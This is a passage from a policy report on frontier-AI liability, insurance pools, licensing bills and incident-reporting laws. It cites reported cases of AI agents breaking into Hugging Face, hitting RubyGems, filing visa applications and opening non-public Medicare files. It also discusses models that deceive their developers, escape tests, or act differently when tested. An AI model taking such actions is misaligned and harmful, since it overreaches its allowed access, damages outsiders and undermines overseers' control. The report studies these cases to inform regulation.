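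In the example above, $4.5 billion of expected harm goes unpaid each year. If the same weakness had a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident, punitive damages of $45 billion per accident would cover that amount. If the yearly chance were only 0.5%, each accident would require $900 billion, more than the company has. Weil's method therefore works in this example only if smaller accidents are at least nine times as common as catastrophes. It would not cover a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

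The main objection is that a court would have to put a figure on a disaster that didn't happen, with no record of similar disasters to consult. The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards more than nine times the plaintiff's actual damages would seldom be lawful. In 2007 it said that courts weighing the harm a defendant might have caused should consider potential harm to the plaintiff, not to strangers, but the danger Weil wants to charge for is almost entirely to strangers.

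He also suggests compulsory insurance. A law could forbid companies to train or run frontier models without, say, $100 billion of cover. In the example, that would raise the sum available to victims from $500 billion to $600 billion, or from 10% to 12% of the damage. The greater benefit would come from the insurer inspecting the developer and charging it more for running greater risks. Shavell found in 2005 that this works only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the company no longer risks its own money.

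Insurers may be unable to cover catastrophic AI losses. They have no history of such losses from which to set a price, and they paid out only about $140 billion for natural disasters worldwide in 2024. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

The Price-Anderson Act dealt with a similar shortage for nuclear power in 1957. Today the owner of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to roughly $165 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. The pool comes to about $16 billion, and victims can't claim more than that from the industry, though Congress has promised to consider further relief. The shared pool has never paid out. Even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island,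 the most serious in American nuclear power, cost insurers only about $71 million.

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a version for frontier AI, in which developers would have strict but limited liability and have to insure it. Suppose five developers each pledged $100 billion to a pool. The pool would match the $500 billion that a single company could pay in the earlier example, and the money would be easier to collect. But a developer that caused a disaster would pay no more than its rivals. Its expected payment would fall from $0.5 billion a year to $0.1 billion, weakening its incentive to take care. The other four, though, would have a reason to watch it. Nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after Three Mile Island.

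The main objection to such a pool is the cap, because victims or taxpayers bear all losses above it, which gives the industry a hidden subsidy. Nuclear operators also need a federal license, so the act never had to keep reactors safe by itself. Mutual inspection among AI companies might require an antitrust exemption, which Hawley rejected at the September hearing, saying "No to the antitrust exemption".

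### What the live proposals cover

Hawley is a sponsor of two of the measures in the table. Of the American proposals, only California's provision is law.

| Measure | Who is liable | For what | Training or internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Harm from careless design, poor warnings, broken promises or defects | Mostly not covered |
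| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking | Probably covered if an agent hacks an outsider |
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan) | Developers | Harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful for a person | Probably covered if an outsider suffers harm |
| California Civil Code section 1714.46 | Anyone already open to suit for developing, modifying or using AI | No new claim, but defendants can't blame the AI's autonomy | Covered if an outsider suffers harm |
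| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Injury, property damage and lost data caused by defects | Not covered |

Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*) in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products and let plaintiffs sue for negligence or, if a product was defective, under strict liability. Plaintiffs challenging a design would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Juries could infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, which would help when nobody can explain a model's behavior. Deployers, the businesses that use a developer's model, would normally be dismissed from a case if the developer could pay.

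But if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. This eases the judgment-proof problem for ordinary harm, since a family could collect from the company that put the chatbot on its website. It would do little to compensate victims of a $5 trillion disaster, and when a developer uses its own model internally, there is no separate deployer to collect from.

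The tests for defects apply at the time of "sale or distribution", and the duty to warn depends on what the developer knew when the product left its control. A model that a developer uses only in its own offices has never been sold and hasn't left the developer's control. A plaintiff might argue that the negligence provision covers such a model, but the rest of the text makes that argument difficult. The bill would probably not have covered Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview.

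Supporters see the bill mainly as a way to help families. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* lists among them the Social Media Victims Law Center and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The cost depends on how many suits succeed. Developers would pass some of it on to customers, and small companies would find it harder to bear than OpenAI would.

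The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Such terms are spreading. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Other bills have followed the AI LEAD Act's design. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft contains similar legal claims, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains, and would repeal Section 230 after two years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced in February, would also apply product liability to AI developers. Both bills rely largely on the idea of a product supplied to a customer.

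So does the European Union's directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and removes the ceiling on damages that the older European rules allowed. But only individuals can claim compensation, and a maker that never put the product on the market or into service isn't liable.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, took another approach in the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on October 1, 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a company that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent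 could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them.

These duties depend on what the agent does, so they would probably apply to one that escaped during training or internal use. The threat of prison also avoids the judgment-proof problem, since executives can be jailed even if the company cannot pay damages. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a biological weapon or to a chatbot that harmed a child.

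National Law Review reports that the draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make developers liable for harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, as a way to sue over hacking. If the broader description is right, Trahan's draft comes closest to a single rule for both problems, because defrauding a pensioner and attacking a power grid are both unlawful for a person. Judges would have to decide how to treat offenses that depend on intent, since it is unclear what it means for a model to intend something. The draft as described doesn't address developers that can't pay damages.

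Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

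In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code and models. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI called the break-in the most severe activity of its kind it had found from its models and said an internal-only research model was mainly responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

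Under existing law, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence and argue that a reasonable company would have contained its agents better. OpenAI couldn't defend itself under California law by arguing that the agents acted on their own. The current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would help less, because it mostly requires intentional access, and OpenAI could deny that it intended any.

The AI LEAD Act would help Hugging Face less than its sponsors' speeches suggest. It would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, but OpenAI hadn't sold or distributed the research model that was mainly responsible. Also, the parties the bill allows to sue are the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Hugging Face, as a company, would have to persuade a court that it counted as one of them, or persuade an attorney general to bring the case.

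The Hawley and Murphy bill fits the facts much better. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it could hardly claim not to know about them. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A court would have to decide whether such monitoring was enough. Prosecutors couldn't use the new law against OpenAI for the July break-in, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. Trahan's draft would also fit, since a person who broke into Hugging Face would be breaking the law.

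Weil's proposal would treat the break-in as a near miss. If Hugging Face proved a hypothetical $20 million in losses, the Supreme Court's usual limit would allow punitive damages of about $180 million, or 0.4% of the $45 billion in the earlier example.

Victims also need to know whom to sue. In May 2026 an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to suspend new signups. Independent researchers later blamed OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. Other incidents cause almost no loss to sue over. Agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The government's damages would be trivial, although the loss of control might matter a great deal.

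### The White House meeting of November 12

The Trump administration at first took a firm line on such incidents. In October, Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, said of developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, pointed to existing product-liability law.

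On November 12 the task force took a softer approach at a closed meeting, which is publicly known only through officials' accounts. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' Arabic version of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said task force members had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Companies may otherwise stay silent because their reports could become evidence against them.

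CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which relies on an administration spokesperson, describes a different group of beneficiaries. In that account, the task force discussed ways for banks, power companies and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Protecting the victims of an attack would not affect developers' incentives, but protecting developers would weaken those incentives just as Congress was considering how to strengthen them.

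Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, take the second view and call the move a "new rule" that protects AI developers from damages over hacks like the one at Hugging Face. The two news reports describe advice to agencies or a discussion of options, not a rule. An agency that followed the advice could decline to penalize a company, but it couldn't cancel a negligence suit in a California court. Immunity from private suits would generally need an act of Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks, and it expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

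## Would licensing large training runs answer any popular complaint?

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in can only come after the damage, but a licensing law would require a developer to get permission before it trained, used or released a powerful model. The government could later revoke that permission. Such a law could cover training and internal deployment, which most liability proposals miss. What a developer had to prove to get the license would determine whether the law also helped a laid-off claims clerk, a household with a rising electricity bill or the parent of a teenager who talks to a chatbot.

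### How a license would work

The law needs a trigger that determines which projects require a license. Lawmakers can base it on compute, money or what a model can do. A developer whose project meets the trigger applies, describing the planned training run, how it will protect the weights and which tests it will carry out. The regulator, or an auditor it trusts, checks the model for dangerous abilities and sets conditions. For example, the regulator might allow training but forbid staff to use the model until it passes a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. Inspectors visit during the run, and the regulator suspends or withdraws the license if the developer breaks a condition or a later test finds a new danger.

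A licensing trigger based on a model's abilities would be the most accurate, but nobody can test a model before it has been trained. Permission to start training has to depend on something the developer knows in advance, so several bills use compute and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

A threshold like that goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, to train a model that can plan a serious attack on a power grid. If better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds every year, the same ability takes about 3.3 × 10^26 operations in 2027, 1.1 × 10^26 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^25 in 2029, when a developer would no longer need a license to train it. If 10^26 operations cost $200 million throughout, the cost of the run also falls from $2 billion to about $74 million, so many more companies can afford it.

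A regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering that ability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed of the bills, would let the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. The bill counts the compute a developer uses to refine a finished model, but when a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, it doesn't add the large model's compute to the small model's total. Its drafters knew of this method, because the bill's emergency orders cover models trained this way.

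The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its threshold at $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, so the threshold allows more computing as prices fall. With prices falling 30% a year and the same gains in efficiency, the largest model below the threshold after two years would have about 18 times as much effective compute as today's. But the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year, and could raise or lower the threshold.

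### From audits to a ban

The proposals range from checks on a developer's own safety plan to a ban on some systems. The bills in the table, like the tax bills, will lapse in January 2027.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Audits, and obeying emergency orders | Commerce Department | In House committees; one sponsor is rewriting it |
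| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of compute and $500 million in yearly revenue | Keeping the ability to shut a system down | Homeland Security Department | Introduced in the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Government testing before release | Energy Department | Introduced in the Senate |
| National AI Charter Act | Being an AI company | Holding a charter, renewed every ten years | Congress and a new authority | Framework, not yet a bill |
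| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dangerous abilities | Stopping, then seeking authorization | New cabinet department | In committee |

The mildest form of licensing is an independent audit, done by a body the developer doesn't control. Illinois's SB 315 relies on such audits, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it among the state statutes that the FRONTIER Act would displace. California's AB 1405 (2025) would have made AI auditors enroll with the state and meet independence rules. As first written, the state's SB 813 (2025) would have let approved private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defense against some injury suits, which would have weakened the financial pressure of liability.

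Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety report when it releases the model and to tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to write a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, points out that this auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a government-licensed auditor would judge whether the framework was good enough. That auditor would report at least twice a year and cover internal use as well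 as released models.

The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who thinks a model could cure diseases may therefore accept more danger from it. The bill doesn't explain how to compare benefits with risk.

The bill would license auditors but only require large developers to register. A large developer could not train or run a frontier model without an annual filing that lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the Commerce Department would have no power to refuse the filing. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, which OpenAI takes in about every five seconds if its sales are near $70 billion a year.

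The emergency orders come closer to withdrawing a license. If a model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A first order would normally last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with new evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. With these powers, the government could have stopped Anthropic from using Mythos Preview internally if it had learned enough about the model during those six weeks.

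The orders would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. This matters because the administration has already acted without such an order, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

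Trahan has since begun work on a stronger version, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would displace only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Representative Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill would apply later, since Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident. It also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied. The government could answer that the agents had left the test environment.

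The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Changing the threshold for coverage would take a joint resolution of Congress. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills. Because the testing is tied to release, it would not cover models deployed only internally.

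Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license AI companies rather than training runs. Under her National AI Charter Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve each AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities before release, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework doesn't define an AI company, so it's unclear how many firms would need a charter.

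Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department has rules and a review process. Developers would then need authorization to build advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The president would choose the department's head, so a president who wanted to end the pause could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules.

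The scope of the bill's permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents have already done the second, so the ban would cover existing systems if meeting one criterion were enough.

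### What a worker, a ratepayer or a parent would gain

The claims clerk would gain very little from the FRONTIER Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths, injuries and property damage, so it would not cover a model that replaced a million clerks without causing any of these. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call described the 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June as focused on model safety and effects on the workforce, but the bill they introduced seven weeks later has no workforce provisions. The Risk Evaluation Act names labor markets among its concerns, but its tests would only provide information about coming changes and would not protect the clerk from them.

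A pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose would help her more, by delaying models that could take over the rest of her office's work. It would not withdraw the models that can already process claims.

Household electricity bills would hardly change either. If a license held up a training run for three months, the developer would probably use the same chips to serve customers, and the data center would draw about as much power as before. Congress is dealing with grid costs in separate legislation. Crowell & Moring report that the permitting bill the Senate advanced 73 to 25 on November 9 would direct the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from data centers' transmission costs.

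A training license would add little to the protection that state laws can give children. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on developers' catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, but states could still pass laws to protect minors, including rules on age checks and content that encourages self-harm. A companion chatbot can run on a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a frontier model could pass every test for weapons and hacking while giving a suicidal teenager terrible answers.

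### Adding social conditions to the license

Lawmakers could try to close these gaps by adding license conditions that go beyond preventing catastrophe. Jayapal's charter goes furthest. It would require companies to recognize unions, bargain with their workers, and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These terms would help AI companies' own workers, but the clerk works for an insurer, which would need no charter unless the final definition of an AI company were very wide.

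A child-safety test would suit a licensing regulator better than most other social conditions on a license. The regulator's staff would already have access to models before release and would know how to probe them for harmful answers. The regulator would need child psychologists as well as weapons experts, and the law would have to apply the test to any product that many children use, even if its model took little compute to train.

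A state utility commission can easily check grid costs because it knows what a utility such as ComEd spent on a substation. An AI regulator's experts on cyberattacks would not know this, but the regulator could ask for a certificate from the commission showing that the developer had paid these costs. This would add almost no work for the regulator. The condition would still miss a cloud company that built data centers only to serve other firms' customers.

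Job-impact assessments look like the least promising condition of approval. How many clerks lose their jobs depends on what insurers do with the model after release, and the regulator would have no threshold for passing an assessment. It would either approve every assessment, which would protect no one, or refuse models for being too useful, which would turn a safety license into a general limit on automation. Requiring license holders to report which occupations use their models, and for which tasks, would be more practical. The Labor Department could use the reports to choose which workers to help, as Warner's fund would require.

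Any extra duty would take time from a small staff. The federal testing body's maximum budget of $10 million would pay for 40 people, assuming $250,000 per person. Some conditions would also bring political fights into technical work. Senator Blackburn has proposed yearly outside audits of high-risk systems for bias against political viewpoints, according to MeriTalk. An auditor that had to rule on whether a chatbot was fair to conservatives would make enemies who could then attack its findings on biological weapons.

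Banking law offers a way to handle public complaints separately from safety. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators grade banks on how well they lend in poorer neighborhoods and consider the grade when a bank asks to merge or open a branch. A poor grade can block expansion, but it doesn't affect whether regulators judge the bank to be sound. An AI law could likewise have regulators consider a developer's record on jobs or children when it asks to expand, without changing the safety decision. The act is still disputed. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that House Democrats warned regulators in September against weakening it.

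Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, avoids the problem by keeping the provisions separate. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan in which independent auditors would check frontier models before release. Separate rules would require human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and would let people challenge decisions that AI influenced, which would help a job applicant rejected by an automated system.

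### Evidence from drug approval

Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports Jayapal's plan by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which all need permission to do business. Of these three approval systems, the one for drugs has the most useful record, because researchers have measured its benefits and drawbacks.

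A license required only for selling AI models would not cover models that companies use internally. American drug law had a similar gap in September 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of its safety, and the application was still pending when doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, with about 17 known cases in the United States. But the company had already given American doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials, which did not need approval at the time.

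In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and gave the Food and Drug Administration control over trials. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and that patients had lost more by missing out on useful drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. The number also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

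Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of FDA review, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed some of their data. The finding is a reason for caution about AI bills that rely on industry fees. Jayapal's bill would use them to fund a regulator, and the FRONTIER Act would use them to fund its registry. Fees are less risky when the law doesn't promise companies a quick decision in return.

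Drug approval addresses both everyday and catastrophic concerns because patients who want a pill that works and officials who fear another thalidomide need the same evidence from the same trials. An AI license doesn't have this advantage, since a test of whether a model can help design a virus doesn't show a parent how the model talks to her son. AI tests are also easier to fool, because a model, unlike a pill, might behave differently when it is being tested. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's deception of its developer is a reportable incident.

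### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing worry first that it protects today's largest companies from competition. An audit costs roughly the same for a firm of any size. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 6% of yearly spending for a developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's three-year spending line of $1 billion, but 0.6% for one at the $10 billion line. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes a cosponsor's reply that the bill covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". That is a good answer for small companies, which would have no obligations. But the bill covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory with $20 billion from investors and nothing on sale would need no framework or audit, even if it trained the most dangerous model in the world. The kill-switch bill would not cover it either.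 Jayapal's charter, which every AI company would need, would cover it but would also burden small firms more.

The industry might also shape the rules to suit itself. Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes through a blueprint for federal regulation that OpenAI published on June 2, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill by October. President Trump is suspicious of the companies' support, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when industry leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The text of a proposal is better evidence of whether it favors the industry than the motives of the company behind it. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law &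 AI, a think tank, calls the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act also has a capture problem, because each very large developer would choose its own auditor. Auditors would have a reason to be lenient to keep their clients, and the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the Commerce Department could revoke an auditor's license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, and Congress's investigators would report on the auditors' independence every year.

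Others fear political control more than industry control. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but warns that under the Sanders and Casar bill a cabinet agency would decide which systems go ahead. Emergency powers raise the same worry, since the president can fire the commerce secretary, who could act without the agreement of the department's own AI official. To limit these powers, the FRONTIER Act would require written findings, expiry dates and court review, although courts normally could not hear a challenge to the first 45-day order until a final order replaced it. The government could already make Anthropic suspend its models, so it would arguably have less freedom under this bill than without it.

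Since nobody can recall published weights, a strict license could amount to a ban on publishing the largest models, which would hurt the universities and small companies that build on them. Regulators could limit that harm by testing each model with its safeguards removed and refusing publication only if the results were dangerous. The 2029 example above is harder to deal with, because by then an open model with the same dangerous ability would fall below the compute threshold, and nobody would have to test it.

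The FRONTIER Act would cover a Chinese company that offered a large model to American customers, but not one that trained and used it entirely in China, so some foreign competitors would escape its requirements. Supporters can reply that a few weeks of testing would set a developer back much less than a pause would, and that many buyers abroad might prefer a model that had passed. These replies are weaker as a defense of the ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls, but its domestic pause would begin without waiting for other countries to agree.

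## Can incident disclosure inform the public and warn of catastrophe?

A licensing regulator must judge a model before much has gone wrong with it, whereas a duty to report incidents provides evidence from failures. Reporting doesn't stop a developer from training or selling anything, so its value depends on what other people do with the information. A regulator might notice that agents keep escaping from their tests, and a parent might learn how often a chatbot has harmed children. Legislators have designed most existing reporting laws to inform regulators.

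Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and reads files on a hospital's server. A reporting law has to define an incident, and a definition that requires physical injury would leave this event out. The law has to set a deadline, which could run from the event or from when somebody at the company notices it. It has to name a recipient, such as a regulator, the police or the hospital. It needs a rule on publication, because nobody else will see a report that stays in a government file. It also has to protect those who report, since the company may fear that the hospital's lawyers will use the report against it, and the engineer who found the evidence may fear losing her job.

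### California, New York, the European Union and Cantwell's framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke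 that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Only this fourth kind can be reported before anyone has come to harm.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries would have covered Anthropic's six weeks of using Mythos Preview internally if Anthropic assessed that risk. The public can't request any of these documents. From 2027 the office will instead give the legislature a yearly report that combines incidents and removes names. The report may contain little detail because the law covers only a handful of companies.

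New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law but requires developers to report within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by postponing a formal finding. The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

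The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers smaller harms. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes these models include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. Serious incidents include a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover.

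Senator Cantwell's framework would have developers promptly report "material" incidents. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, these include agents that escape their developer's control, models with dangerous hacking abilities, breakdowns of essential safeguards and unsafe forms of recursive self-improvement. None of these has to involve an injury. Dashes in the table mark points that the summary leaves out.

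| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Deception of the developer; certain deaths, injuries and mass damage | Same as California | Harm to one person or more, serious damage, serious cyber breaches | Loss of control, dangerous abilities, failed safeguards |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Promptly" |
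| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | – |
| Publication | Yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymous summary from 2028 | None required | – |
| Protection for staff | Specific rules for safety staff | None in the act itself | EU whistleblower directive | – |

### The Medicare portal

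On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on September 10, 84 days after the event.

Opening files doesn't by itself injure anyone or do $1 billion of damage, so most of SB 53's definition doesn't apply. California could have required a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, but its law wasn't yet in force.

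The European code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Commission could argue that this incident was one. OpenAI could reply that it happened in Australia and that EU law doesn't protect Australian health records. Cantwell's framework fits best, because an agent that opens files without permission is a plausible case of lost control.

The table shows the last day for a report if each set of rules had applied.

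| Rules | Would they have required a report? | Deadline if OpenAI learned on August 1 | Deadline if OpenAI learned on August 31 | Would the public have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | August 16 | September 15 | No |
| New York RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not | August 4 | September 3 | No |
| EU code, as a cyber breach | Arguable | August 6 | September 5 | Not necessarily |
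| Cantwell's framework, had it been law | Probably | No fixed date | No fixed date | – |

OpenAI's September 10 report would have met California's deadline only if the company learned of the intrusion on or after August 26. It would have missed the New York and European deadlines no matter which day in August the company learned of the intrusion.

New York nearly had a law that fit this case. The version that Hochul first signed, in 2025, covered events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model that acts on its own in ways no user requested. According to National Law Review, that version also covered the escape of weights and critical failures of technical controls. Before the law took effect, the 2026 amendment replaced this list with California's. The change gave companies a single definition for both states and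 may spare the office many trivial reports, since models do things every day that nobody asked for. But the state lost its best chance of hearing about an intrusion like the one in Australia.

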